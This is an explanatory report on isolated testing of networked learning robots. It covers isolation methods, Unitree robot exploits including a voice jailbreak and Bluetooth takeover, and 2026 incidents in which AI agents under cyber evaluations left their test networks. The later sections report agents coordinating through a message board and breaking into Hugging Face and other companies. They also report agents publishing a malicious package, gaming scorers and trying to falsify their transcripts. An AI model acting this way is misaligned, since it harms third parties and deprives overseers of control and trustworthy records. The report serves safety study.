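# Testing connected learning robots on isolated networks before deployment

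## Connected learning robots and the argument for isolated testing

A connected learning robot learns part of its behaviour from data and uses a network for control, updates, data or remote operation. Humanoid robots are the most visible recent kind. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes them moving out of laboratories into factories, warehouses and homes, in fleets that share tasks and learned skills.

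Developers often test a connected learning robot on an isolated test network before allowing it online. Such a network keeps the system under test from reaching outside systems. The strictest kind, an air gap, has no wired or wireless connection to any outside network. Isolation keeps any damage from misbehavior inside the test hall, and good behavior there gives developers a reason to connect the robot. The strength of that reason depends on what the robot has learned, whether it keeps learning, and how much of its system runs on remote computers.

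### How a robot learns

The learned part of a robot is its policy, the rule that turns what the robot senses into what it does. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) defines it as a mapping from current observations to future actions. For a walking robot, the observations include joint states, contact signals and motion-sensor readings, and the actions are target positions or torques for the joints (Alfarra, Mazzaglia et al., *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies*, 2026). A policy is written π_θ(a | o), the probability of action a given observation o, where θ stands for the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Nobody writes this rule by hand or can check it by reading it, so developers run it and watch what the robot does. Both the observations o and the parameters θ can differ between a test and real use.

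*Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026) divides the methods for setting θ into two broad families. In imitation learning, people demonstrate a task and training adjusts θ until the policy reproduces their actions. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries actions and training shifts θ towards those that earn more reward. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) explains that developers score a policy trained by imitation on situations from the demonstrations, but once the policy runs, its own actions change the situations it meets next. If a gripper lands a centimetre off, the policy must base its next action on a view that perhaps no demonstrator produced. So even a policy with fixed parameters can behave differently in a place that differs only slightly from the one where it passed its tests.

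The parameters may also change. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) sorts robot learning into four stages: pre-training, offline fine-tuning, online adaptation and continuous learning. The first two normally happen before release. After release, a robot can learn from data its maker pools across a fleet, or learn by itself on the job.

Fleet learning is the better developed of these. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks, including restocking groceries and making tea. They used the robots' successes, failures and human corrections to train one shared policy, then sent the improved policy back to the robots. The average success rate reached 95%. They treat deployment as a source of training, whereas earlier practice treated it as the end of training, and they note that real-world deployment "is not a fixed test distribution".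 In *SOP* (2026), a system from the robot maker AGIBOT, a learner in the cloud trains on the fleet's experience, and the new parameters typically reach the robots within seconds to tens of seconds. The robots apply them between attempts at a task, so the policy does not change mid-attempt. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports the same kind of loop with 96 robots, which raised success at packaging phones from 79.2% to 98.3%. Robots in that fleet could run different versions of the policy at the same time, which already makes it awkward to certify the policy as a single thing.

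Learning on the job needs no fleet, and it may need no network either. Alfarra and colleagues strapped weights of 2 and 3 kg to the calf of a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, and let it adapt using only its own computer. Training had produced a critic alongside the policy: a second network that estimates how well an action will turn out. On the robot, the critic stayed frozen. The software kept a small memory of the moments the critic rated worst and at intervals nudged θ towards actions that the critic rated higher. The robot received no reward signal and no human labels, and it did better than the same robot without adaptation. The catch is that the critic also learned under the old conditions, so the judge of each change is itself working outside its experience. (The method includes a correction for an overconfident critic, for this reason.)

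Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, updated a simulated four-legged robot after every step. The robot recovered from a disabled leg or a slippery floor, with success rates up to 90% better than the original policy's. They also warn that one large update from a noisy signal can make performance collapse, and they saw performance decline over time in tasks with a robot arm. They report that the leading approaches in robotics still generally learn offline, in batches. Present evidence therefore suggests that changes after the test will come mostly from fleet updates, and that learning on board will be rarer and less stable.

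### What "connected" covers

The most important connection is to a model in the cloud. Large models need more computing power than many robots carry, so designers split the work between the cloud and the robot. *Communication-Aware Robot Execution for Cloud Inference under Spatially Heterogeneous Connectivity* (2026) describes a design in which the cloud model interprets an instruction and picks a target, while a controller on the robot works out a feasible path and handles safety in real time. *ECHO* (2026) splits the work at a lower level of control, with the cloud model generating the motion itself in short chunks and a controller on board a humanoid tracking it.

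Network delay limits how much of a robot's computation can move to a server. In *TANGO* (2026), a navigation system for humanoids, camera images take about 20 milliseconds to reach the server. The low-level controller runs about 200 times a second, so it completes about four cycles before an image arrives. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that planning, learning and model updates can tolerate the network delay but balance cannot, because a late correction can make a humanoid fall. A robot that handles objects from a steady base can tolerate more delay. The 96 robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* took all their actions from a policy in the cloud, and slow replies only slowed them down.

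The other connections are more ordinary and easy to forget when setting up a test. The Unitree G1, a humanoid already on sale, has most of them. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, took one apart and monitored its traffic. He lists cloud connections for software updates and remote operation, and he found persistent telemetry, meaning data about the robot's state and surroundings that it sends to outside servers. CIIRC's *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, a guide from a research institute at the Czech Technical University, says this happens every 300 seconds, but cautions that the public evidence rests mainly on two studies from 2025. The G1 also has Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. Bluetooth is a short-range radio that Unitree's robots use in setting up the Wi-Fi connection, as *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) describes, and it keeps working when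 the building's internet line is unplugged.

### A warehouse robot

In a hypothetical example, a company wants to use a legged robot in a warehouse. The robot is 1.7 m tall and weighs 60 kg, so it could injure someone if it fell on them. An onboard movement policy keeps it upright. A planning model in the cloud receives the orders and the robot's camera images, then chooses which shelf to visit and the sequence for picking items. Each week, the robot receives an update that its maker has trained on data from the whole fleet.

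This design is conventional. Like the systems above, it puts the planner in the cloud and the controller on board, and its weekly updates are less frequent than the exchange in *SOP* or the nightly skill update in Nguyen and colleagues' factory example. If the connection drops, the robot can still stand and walk, but it gets no new plan.

Now the company puts the robot in a hall with an air gap. The movement policy runs as before, but the robot can't reach the planning model unless someone installs a copy inside the hall. It also can't send telemetry out of the hall or receive the weekly update.

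### The two jobs of an isolated test

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) give the clearest statement of what such a hall is for, though they were writing about a more extreme case. *The AGI Containment Problem* is about how to test an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with abilities at or above the human level, when its developers do not know what it can do or what its goals are. In their account, a container for such tests should let researchers test safely and give them results they can trust.

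An air gap helps with safety. It cuts down the ways in and out, although Babcock and colleagues note that developers may make unintended connections to get around technical problems. For the second job they find it insufficient, because it does nothing to protect the test data or the test hardware. Their list of requirements shows how much lies outside the network cable. A container should:

- block unintended channels in and out;
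- keep logs and debugging records out of the control of the system under test;
- support checks that shut the system down if it misbehaves;
- make runs repeatable from the same inputs;
- return the hardware to a clean state after each test;
- stop experiments that run side by side from passing information to each other.

An air gap helps with the first of these, but the rest need other measures. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) also asked why researchers should not simply disconnect the machine. They gave the same answer, that disconnection does not protect the integrity of the tests or the monitoring systems, and does not prevent lasting changes to the hardware.

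Most of the list applies to warehouse robots, even if they are not AGI, because it does not depend on a motive to falsify records. A robot's movement policy has no such motive. Deliberate tampering is more of a concern with the planning model, and only as far as that model is capable of it. Suppose the robot completes fifty runs in the hall. If it learns on the job, the last run tests different parameters from the first, and the robot keeps what it learned unless someone resets it. If the robot's own computer keeps the only log, a software fault can erase the record of a near-fall. Resetting the robot between runs and recording them with wall cameras would address these two problems, neither of which involves the network.

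Isolated testing also involves a circularity that better engineering does not remove. Developers decide how strictly to isolate a system based on what they think it can do, but they learn what it can do mainly by testing it. In the words of Babcock and colleagues, "the tests that would reveal whether testing is safe are not necessarily safe themselves". In response, they sorted containment measures into three grades. Light measures, such as firewalls and virtual machines, add little burden; medium measures noticeably slow the work; and heavy measures severely limit what the system can do. The 2017 paper calls containment a tool for testing and development, and leaves long-term safety to properties of the system itself. Babcock and colleagues never claimed that containment makes a system fit for release.

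### The argument in four premises

The case for relying on an isolated test asks for more than that. Set out in full, it has four premises:

1. The network is isolated. Nothing the robot does during the test reaches an outside system, and nothing outside reaches the robot.
2. Behaviour in isolation represents behaviour online.
3. The robot tested is the robot deployed, with the same parameters, software and hardware, and the same model in the cloud.
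4. People or safety devices can stop, in time, whatever the test missed.

If all four hold, a robot that passes is safe enough to connect. Isolation makes the test safe to run. Whether the result predicts the robot's later behavior depends on the second premise, about the observations o, which change when the robot goes online, and the third, about the parameters θ, which change when it learns. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, identify continuous learning as one of the features that existing safety testing handles badly, and they propose mandatory testing and certification for robots that run on AI. Such a certificate would have the same problem, because it would describe θ as it was on the day of the test.

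The premises also affect one another. Stricter isolation can make the test less representative. CIIRC rates offline use of the G1 as the strongest protection against data leaks, but adds that the owner loses remote management and parts of the AI workflow. Removing the warehouse robot's planner likewise makes it safer to test but less like the robot that will be deployed. A dependable way to stop the robot, such as an emergency stop or a remote command, lowers the demands on everything else. A mediocre test would be enough if people could always stop the robot before it did harm, but the test needs to be more accurate as stopping the robot becomes less certain.

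### Two senses of "adequate"

Calling a test "adequate" can mean that passing it is enough to begin a limited trial, or enough for unrestricted deployment. People who disagree about isolated testing may be using the word differently.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* reports that its final phone-packaging policy succeeded in 118 of 120 trials (98.3%), on two robots that had supplied none of the training data. At that rate, one robot packing 40 phones a day would fail about twice in three days, with someone standing by to see it. A fleet of 96 robots each packing 500 phones a day would fail about 800 times a day. The true failure rate is uncertain. If the trials were independent, two failures in 120 are compatible with anything from roughly 0.2% to 6%. The same arithmetic applies to more dangerous failures, such as a 60 kg robot falling over.

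For the warehouse robot, a limited trial might mean one machine in a fenced aisle, with no weekly updates and a person at the stop button. Freezing the software makes the third premise largely true, and the fence and button make the fourth more likely to hold, so the isolated test only has to show that the robot is fit to enter that aisle. Unrestricted deployment removes these safeguards. The robot works among people, the planner and the policy both change, and the isolated test has to show that the robot is fit for situations that nobody arranged.

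## What makes a test network isolated, and why robots make it harder

People call a network isolated whether they have disconnected it from everything or only put it behind a firewall. The first premise in the argument for isolated testing requires something close to complete disconnection, because it rules out traffic in either direction. Most isolation methods come from offices and power plants, where machines stay in place and a technician can trace every cable. These methods are harder to apply to a robot, which has several radios and can move around.

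### Kinds of isolation

A segmented network is part of a larger network that a switch or firewall separates from the rest. The separation is often made only in software, as with a virtual LAN (VLAN), which lets one physical switch act as several. Segmentation can keep a misbehaving robot away from the company's payroll server, but it does not by itself cut the robot off from the internet.

A filtered network allows traffic only to a list of approved services. The warehouse robot's list might have three entries: the planning model, the telemetry server and the update server. But each of those services has connections of its own, and anything that can pass through one of them can get further. (The next section covers the 2026 incidents in which AI systems under test reached real systems.)

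A one-way link, or data diode, carries data in only one direction. In the simplest design, an optical fibre has only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no software fault can reverse the flow. An operator can point the link outward to publish readings from a machine that nobody outside should control, or inward to bring data to a machine that should leak nothing. Most network protocols require replies, so they fail across a diode unless a computer on each side simulates the responses of the machine on the other side.

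An air gap cuts every wired and wireless link to the outside, but data can still cross it on a USB stick or a laptop. The Stuxnet malware crossed the air gap at an Iranian nuclear plant on a USB stick.

A simulated internet consists of copies of outside services and traffic that run inside an isolated test network. It gives the robot something to connect to, so more of its functions work without access to the real internet, but it does not make the network more isolated.

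A radio-shielded room has conductive walls, which weaken radio signals that pass through them. It does nothing about cables.

| Kind | What it blocks | What it still lets through | What the warehouse robot loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmented network | Traffic to the company's other machines | Internet traffic, unless a firewall rule stops it; the robot's own radios | Nothing, unless its orders come from another segment |
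| Filtered network | Network traffic to services not on the list | Anything the listed services pass on; the robot's own radios | Any function whose server is not on the list |
| One-way link, outward | Everything coming in over the link | Telemetry and logs | Plans from the cloud model; weekly updates |
| One-way link, inward | Everything going out over the link | Updates and orders | Telemetry; useful plans, since the planner gets no camera images |
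| Air gap | Every network connection to the outside | USB sticks, laptops, sound, light | Cloud planner, telemetry, weekly updates |
| Simulated internet inside an air gap | The same as the air gap | The same as the air gap | The real planner, though a copy can replace it; telemetry to the maker; new updates, until someone carries them in |
| Radio-shielded room | Most radio signals through the walls | Cables; radio between devices inside; USB sticks | Wireless links to anything outside; nothing, if a cable feeds an access point inside |

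The planner is the hardest function to isolate because the robot must send camera images out to it and receive plans back, which a one-way link cannot support. A company that wants to test the two together must either open a two-way connection, which gives up strict isolation, or persuade whoever runs the model to supply a copy for the hall.

Radio is the other weak point. Segmentation, filters and diodes act only on traffic that passes through the network equipment, so they cannot stop a Bluetooth signal that goes directly from the robot to a phone in the car park. An air gap excludes such links by definition, but someone still has to ensure that there are none. Only the shielded room blocks them without relying on the robot's own settings.

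### Zones and conduits

IEC 62443, a family of security standards for industrial control equipment, already provides terms for planning isolation. It divides a plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and conduits, which are the controlled links between them. The operator sets a target security level and then chooses technical controls to reach it.

CIIRC applies the scheme to a humanoid by treating the robot as an untrusted machine in a zone with no direct internet access. A firewall blocks all traffic by default. The few exceptions go through a proxy, a relay that checks who is connecting. The proxy is in a buffer network between the zone and the outside. A computer inside the zone runs the AI models that would normally run in the cloud, and a separate server collects logs from the firewall, the proxy and the robot.

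In the warehouse company's hall, the robot and a local copy of its planner could form one zone, the wall cameras and log server another, and the office a third. One conduit would carry logs from the robot to the log server. This conduit could be a data diode, so that nothing on the log server could affect the robot. A second conduit would bring in the weekly update through the proxy after a person had approved it. No conduit would connect the robot to the office. The company would then have a short list of permitted traffic, and an auditor could treat anything else as a fault.

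The scheme works less well for robots than for pumps. A firewall at the edge of a zone does not inspect traffic between machines inside the zone, so two robots under test in the same hall may each need their own. Zone boundaries are also fixed on a network diagram, but the area a robot's radio link covers changes as the robot walks.

### Channels that a network diagram leaves out

Robots are harder to isolate than office computers because they have more radios and sensors. A technician can almost isolate an office computer by removing its wireless card and unplugging its cable. Besides Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, the Unitree G1 has a depth camera, a laser scanner and an array of four microphones, according to the manufacturer's material that CIIRC cites. In the conference talk *Skynet Starter Kit*, Qu, Xu and Xiao of the security firm DARKNAVY describe hijacking Unitree's humanoids through several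 channels, including LoRa, a low-power radio link. *How secure are robots?*, an interview from ZHAW, a Swiss university that owns a G1, mentions an ultra-wideband link that lets Unitree's robot dog follow its owner.

A microphone is not a network connection under any of the definitions above, yet Qu and colleagues report that one spoken or typed sentence was enough to bypass the restrictions on a humanoid's onboard language model and then take full control of the robot. A visitor or a loudspeaker could still deliver a sentence in a hall with a perfect air gap. It is less clear whether the sentence would be enough there, because i-HLS's *This Robot Attack Didn’t Need the Internet in Order to Spread*, which relays another outlet's account of a DARKNAVY demonstration, describes the robot as online when the researchers took control of it by voice.

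Researchers have also used radio emissions, heat and sound to get data out of isolated computers. These methods require malicious software already on the machine, and for most robots they are much less of a concern than their ordinary radios. But robots do come with the speaker and microphone needed to send data by sound.

A radio check made in one position may not hold after the robot moves. If a technician checks the radios while the robot hangs in its harness in the middle of a hall, 30 m from the street, the result no longer applies once the robot is standing at the loading door. A shielded room is better as long as its door stays shut, but a humanoid robot may be able to open it.

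### What researchers found in Unitree's robots

Most of the public evidence concerns one maker, Unitree. In IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), Mayoral-Vilches explains that researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are affordable and easy to get. The lack of similar findings about other makers is therefore weak evidence that their robots are safer. In *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*, Qiao (2025) reports that DARKNAVY needed an hour to take over a four-legged robot from Deep Robotics, another maker. An engineer Qiao interviewed blames habits from the research market, where makers leave remote login and low-level control on for developers' convenience.

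Mayoral-Vilches gives the fullest account of what the G1 sends out. Within about five seconds of starting up, the robot connected to two servers, which he places in China, and stayed connected. One program used the connections to report the robot's state, and another used them to receive updates and commands. The messages, which he captured before the robot encrypted them, contained battery voltages and temperatures, the robot's tilt and heading, motor positions, a list of running services, and processor and memory use.

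His figures for the volume of this traffic are inconsistent. In ten minutes he counted 187,378 bytes to the main server and 27,301 to the other. He also gives rates of 1.03 and 0.39 megabits per second, but 187,378 bytes in 600 seconds is only about 2.5 kilobits per second, about 400 times lower than the higher rate. Perhaps the megabit figures describe short bursts. The difference matters because one megabit per second is enough for live video and 2.5 kilobits is not. His abstract lists audio and visual data among the data the robot transmits, but he describes neither in the captured messages. He did find camera and microphone feeds circulating inside the robot, along with software that could stream video to the cloud. He therefore showed that the robot sends regular status reports and has the means to send sound and pictures. A caption in *Hacking Embodied AI*, an overview from the threat-intelligence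 company Recorded Future, goes further, describing the G1 as quietly transmitting audio and video.

For someone building a filtered network, the telemetry's route matters more than its volume. The program that reports the robot's state and the program that receives updates connected to the same server on the same port, over an encrypted link, so a filter that sorts traffic by address cannot allow the updates and block the telemetry. Mayoral-Vilches also ran an AI security agent on the robot, and the agent found credentials there for the maker's cloud and mapped ways to attack it. He reports that the agent tampered with nothing, but a list of approved services that included the maker's cloud would have left it open to such an attack.

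Mayoral-Vilches founded a robot security company, which gives him a commercial interest in the subject. But he also calls the G1's security architecture probably the most elaborate he knows of in a commercial robot, so other commercial robots may be no more secure.

Testing in a hall with no internet would stop the telemetry, but the robots could still be attacked over Bluetooth. In September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed that anyone within Bluetooth range could take full control of several Unitree models through the interface that owners use to set up Wi-Fi. According to entry *CVE-2025-35027* in the US National Vulnerability Database, the affected models include the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1, which share firmware. The two researchers called the flaw wormable, meaning that one compromised robot could find and compromise others in range without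 human involvement. Their published demonstration only rebooted a robot, so at that point the spread was an inference. According to IEEE Spectrum, they first wrote to Unitree in May and the company stopped answering in July. On 29 September Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes.

Eleven months later, Olivier Laflamme disclosed another attack. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, reports that Laflamme spent about three months on the G1 and could take full control of any unit within Bluetooth range. He could also make the robot join a Wi-Fi network of his choosing, so an attacker near the test hall could have connected it to a network even if the building had none. According to Laflamme, an intruder could also tamper with the onboard AI models or disable collision detection. Either would invalidate a test and might leave no visible trace. He also tried spreading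 the attack from one robot to another, but he used only two robots in one room, which is weak evidence about a warehouse with dozens.

Laflamme reported a separate flaw that can be exploited without radio. It lets another machine on the robot's wired network take full control of the robot, and a firewall at the edge of the zone would not prevent this.

Unitree responded better this time. Paganini reports that the company added an ownership check to its cloud service between 1 July and 6 August 2026, which blocked strangers from using the Bluetooth route, and paid Laflamme $5,000. The faults in the robot's own software are harder to fix. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists firmware up to version 1.5.2 as vulnerable. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that nobody had confirmed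 a firmware release that closed either flaw when Laflamme published on 27 August. The cloud fix protects every G1, even one that never goes online, because the attacker needed the cloud service to use the Bluetooth route. A firmware fix would reach a robot behind an air gap only when someone carried it in, so isolated robots tend to run old software with known vulnerabilities.

### The Shanghai demonstration

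News outlets have reported that researchers at GEEKCon, a security event in Shanghai, took over one robot and used its short-range radio to take over a second that was not connected to any network. If the reports are accurate, an attacker can break into a robot even when it is offline.

The evidence that the attack spread to a second, offline robot is thin. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* describes that robot as "not connected to any network", but it is a short summary of someone else's report. i-HLS attributes its version to the news site Interesting Engineering. Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands* also quotes Interesting Engineering, in a passage that credits the Chinese business outlet Yicai. All three appear to repeat one account. Qiao, who writes for Yicai, saw DARKNAVY take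 over a Unitree humanoid in about a minute. The robot then ignored its controller and rushed at Qiao, swinging a fist. Neither Qiao's article nor the summary that Qu and colleagues published of their own talk mentions a second robot. Recorded Future describes the attack as spreading to nearby units "including those not actively in use", which might only mean that the second robot was idle.

The claim is still plausible, because Laflamme's attack works over Bluetooth, which does not need Wi-Fi or a cable. His two-robot test is better evidence for the same conclusion, so the case against relying on an unplugged cable does not depend on what happened in Shanghai.

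### Why the standard advice is hard to follow

In IEEE Spectrum, Mayoral-Vilches advises owners to connect their robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks and to disable Bluetooth. Recorded Future also recommends segmenting networks and monitoring outgoing telemetry. Owners can set up the network themselves, but whether they can disable Bluetooth depends on the robot. Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges this limit, saying, "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real."

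ZHAW's experience supports his point. The university keeps its G1 off the internet, operates it through an additional onboard computer, and stores it safely because a stranger could reach its Ethernet ports. Its robotics expert, Jorge Pena Queralta, considers the robot unaffected by the 2025 flaw because the researchers do not use Bluetooth. But the robot still contains the radio, and he says the only ways to deal with it are to remove the hardware or to hack the robot and disable the software. An unused radio may still transmit. Someone could check by scanning for the robot's signal with a phone, and ZHAW's conclusion depends on the result.

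Changing the software is no easier. Mayoral-Vilches looked at ways to stop the telemetry and found that a supervising program restarts any service that is shut down, and that the settings that name the servers are encrypted. He believes Unitree designed these obstacles on purpose. Some of them, such as automatic restarts, are also ordinary engineering for a machine that should not lose a service while it is standing. CIIRC warns that opening or modifying the robot voids the warranty, and that an owner who rewrites the firmware can lose the official app and the maker's updates.

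Modifying a robot also makes the test less representative, because a G1 without its Bluetooth module differs slightly from the robot that the company will deploy. The missing module probably doesn't affect how the robot walks, but rewritten firmware might. For a closed product, the company should therefore put as much of the isolation as it can in the walls and the network equipment, and leave the robot unmodified.

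### Checking that the isolation is real

CIIRC recommends that before accepting a humanoid, buyers record its network traffic during first start-up, list its active services and establish what its normal traffic looks like. A test hall needs these checks too, plus others for radio transmissions and data carried on USB sticks, which network recordings miss.

1. List every interface. Include radios, ports, microphones, speakers, cameras, the hand-held controller and any charging dock with a data connection. The manufacturer's specification is a starting point, but security researchers' reports and a look inside the casing may add to it. No later step covers an interface that is missing from this list.

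2. Remove the radios or shield the room, then measure the result. Engineers state shielding in decibels. In open space, shielding of A decibels multiplies the range of a radio link by 10^(−A/20). A link that works at 50 m would work at 5 m through 20 dB of shielding and at 5 cm through 60 dB. An attacker whose directional antenna adds 20 dB gets back a factor of ten, so the room needs a margin. Measure with the robot at the walls and the door, where it will be at its closest to the outside, and include any gaps around cables.

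3. Record all traffic, on the cables and on the air, from the moment the robot starts. The G1 connects within seconds, so a recording that begins after start-up misses the first messages. It also has a reporting interval of 300 seconds, which means that a one-minute sample could easily contain nothing. Silence is ambiguous in any case, because a robot that finds no network may not try to send. A dummy access point with dummy servers behind it will reveal what the robot attempts. The recorder needs a check too: send a known signal from inside the hall and confirm that it appears in the recording.

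4. Control whatever people carry in and out. Phones, laptops and service tools have radios of their own, and a USB stick can bring in a bad update. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) warns that outsiders could alter Unitree's firmware updates and that the robots might then trust them. The warning covered all of the company's current products as of 26 February 2026. The robot's acceptance of a file is therefore no proof that the file is genuine. Keep one set of storage devices for the hall, log each use, and get updates directly from the maker.

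5. Repeat the checks after each update, repair or change of room. An update can switch a radio back on, add a service or change the servers that the robot contacts. The warehouse robot gets a new version every week, so a company that tests it for three months would face about a dozen rounds of checks. It could automate the recordings, or it could freeze the software for the length of the test and accept that the robot will be about a dozen updates out of date when the test ends.

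## When isolation has failed during tests

A network can pass all of these checks and still fail later, because people keep carrying things in and out. The standard historical case is Stuxnet, malware built to damage the centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It crossed an air gap on a USB stick, and the usual account is that someone with work to do at the plant carried it in, perhaps unknowingly. It then changed the centrifuges' speed while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Security researchers discovered it in 2010.

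Stuxnet's makers meant it to cross the air gap, but in 2026 several AI companies found that systems they were testing had left their test networks without anyone intending it. These systems were software agents, not robots. Each agent was a language model that ran commands on a computer, read the results and chose the next command. Most cases come from cybersecurity evaluations, in which the developer instructs the model to break into a target machine inside the test environment and retrieve a secret, called the flag. Developers switch off some safeguards for these tests to measure what the model can do without them.

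### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI believed that it had a filtered network with only one approved destination. In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described "a highly isolated environment" in which the models could only install software packages, through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran itself. The company had tested and validated the environment beforehand, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026).

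But Artifactory had internet access, which it needed to fetch packages. Agents found previously unknown flaws in it and used it to send their own requests to the outside. OpenAI meant to keep these agents apart, but they all had access to Artifactory and used it as a message board. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and estimates that about 700 joined the attack that followed. One permitted service therefore broke two of the requirements on Babcock and colleagues' list, by giving the agents an unintended channel to the outside and by letting experiments that ran side by side pass information to each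 other.

The technical report from OpenAI gives the sequence:

- 26 May: agents in training runs get internet access through Artifactory. Around the same time an internal team notices the message board and some forbidden internet access.
- 27 June: a monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to a cyber evaluation, and the on-call staff advise that the run need not stop.
- 4–5 July: the agents' traffic knocks Artifactory out. Responders find that an intruder has administrator control of it and take it offline.
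- 7 July: cyber evaluations resume.
- 8 July: agents are on the internet again.
- 11–13 July: agents break into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.
- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the intrusion.
- 19–20 July: another alert leads OpenAI to investigate, and it connects its own agents to the attack.

OpenAI took 12 days from the start of the July escape, and nearly eight weeks from the first escape, to understand what had happened, although its staff had seen parts of it in the meantime. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or did not act on, and OpenAI accepts that it should have responded earlier to some of them. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board that colleagues had seen in May.

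Hugging Face, the victim, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had caught the intrusion with the help of its own AI tools, but could not tell which model was behind it. It noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. OpenAI had software that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably generous, since OpenAI made it when it already knew what to look for.

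The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, copied four private code repositories and collected credentials for other internal systems. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions, which found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently related to the test. The agents also used four accounts on other services and separately gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

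The design of the test encouraged the agents to try to get past the isolation. Of the evaluation's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and some of those were probably impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted the answers. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they wrongly believed that it would reject a flag obtained by cheating.

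The failures damaged both the test results and the records. After reaching the internet, agents read the evaluation's published paper and code and worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. Some also tried to falsify their own transcripts. METR found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, while OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors read. The two statements may refer to different records. METR's team had six days on site and relied heavily on AI tools that it describes as often unreliable. It did not check OpenAI's report, so the account of what happened in May and June depends on OpenAI's own statements.

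### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to review 141,006 evaluation runs. The review began on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in each incident, the prompt stated that the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines had an open connection. Irregular, an outside partner, had built the environments. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says that neither knew about the connection.

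The first review missed an incident because the AI agent searching the transcripts overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found this fourth incident in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged for signs of internet access. Anthropic reports that the wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

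| Model | What it did outside the test | Its response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it could not abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in the same depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | Its reasoning identified the company as real, and it carried on |
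| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software; 15 outside systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a company's database | Its reasoning explained the signs away, and it carried on |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Its reasoning first settled on a replica of the entire internet; later it identified the target as real, and it stopped |

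The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January and went undiscovered for about seven months. The earliest of the other three happened in April, about three months before the review. By its first disclosure, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. PyPI's automatic checks removed the malicious package after about an hour, but the removal did not prompt anyone to trace it to the test.

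Anthropic's account of the harm also changed. In July it reported that Opus 4.7 had reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. The later assessment also reports the deleted records. However, Anthropic now believes that all 15 systems that ran the package belonged to security vendors, which install new packages to inspect them.

### What the models did with evidence of a real network

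In July, Anthropic wrote that the models had mistaken real systems for simulated ones, "arguably reasonably". It has since withdrawn that judgment, mainly because of experiments on the Mythos 5 transcript.

One experiment gave fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies answered yes for 79% of the pieces. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly labelled incoming evidence as real only three times, about 1% of all actions. The model could recognise that the evidence was real, but the long record of its own earlier work biased its interpretation.

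In another experiment, researchers restarted the model just before it committed to publishing the package and edited the evidence it saw. When they added signs of a real network, the share of replays in which the model noted in its reasoning that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by that route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

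Reminders worked better when they were recent. Without one, the model never stopped in the replays. When researchers inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope, the model stopped in 90% of replays if the message came immediately before its next step, and in 40% if it came three turns earlier.

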